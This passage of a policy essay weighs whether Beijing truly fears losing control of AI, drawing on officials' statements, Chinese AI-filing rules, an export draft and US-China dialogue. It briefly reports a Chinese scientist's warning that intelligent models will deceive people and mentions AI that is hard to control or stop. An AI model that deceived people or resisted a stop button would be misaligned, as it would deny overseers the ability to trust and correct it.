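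Other Americans think Chinese leaders are truly afraid of losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from China that support this view. MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a reason to look for willing partners, but several of the statements are striking. In July 2026, Xi called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

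Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which gives them some standing, but they do not make policy. Xiao notes that the heads of two leading Chinese developers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, have also recently spoken in public about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation.

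These statements make it hard to argue that the fear is expressed only for foreign audiences, but they do not show how widely Chinese people share it. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the debate's quietness to "control, not consent". If Wang is right, Beijing faces less public pressure to slow down than a democracy would, and scientists' warnings reach the public only as far as officials permit.

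Both governments can make statements easily, so actions that place a burden on Beijing are better evidence. China's domestic rules are the obvious example. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a system in which providers of generative AI and recommendation services that can influence or mobilize the public must file their algorithms and security assessments with the internet regulator. A safety standard also lists tests that providers should run before release. The filing system was still operating in 2026, when Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, listed two newly registered services in Beijing in July and two in Shanghai in September.

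These rules place a significant burden on Chinese companies, and Beijing adopted them without asking Washington for anything. They disprove the claim that China will not regulate its own AI. But they mainly govern what a model may say to the public, which the party would want to control even if it had no fear of losing control of AI. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee added AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons to a safety standard, then removed them in a later draft. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns against letting common ground obscure how China views AI and its strategic importance.

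The October export draft would license new releases of open models almost automatically, which suggests that Beijing does not strongly fear losing control of AI. The draft's ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code is better evidence of concern, but that concern is mainly about misuse, including by criminals.

The evidence also fits poorly with the theory that Beijing talks in order to get chips. Beijing rationed the H200s it was allowed to buy, and it kept the AI Dialogue alive after Washington tightened its controls in November. It may have been hoping for better chips or chipmaking machines later, but it had received very little in return. A government that only wanted to catch up might also propose a cap on the largest training runs, which would bind the American laboratories first because they are ahead. Beijing has not proposed one, perhaps because a cap would need inspections,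 or because it expects to overtake the Americans and would not want a cap then.

Chinese skeptics have their own reasons to doubt Washington's good faith. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials have argued that safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade Congress to support the talks, but a Chinese official who reads it will be more careful about what to share in them.

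The evidence is consistent with Beijing worrying about AI but worrying more about falling behind. Beijing could show that it gives safety more weight than keeping up by blocking the release of a Chinese model because testers found it hard to control, even though American rivals were selling something similar. Neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly reported such a case.
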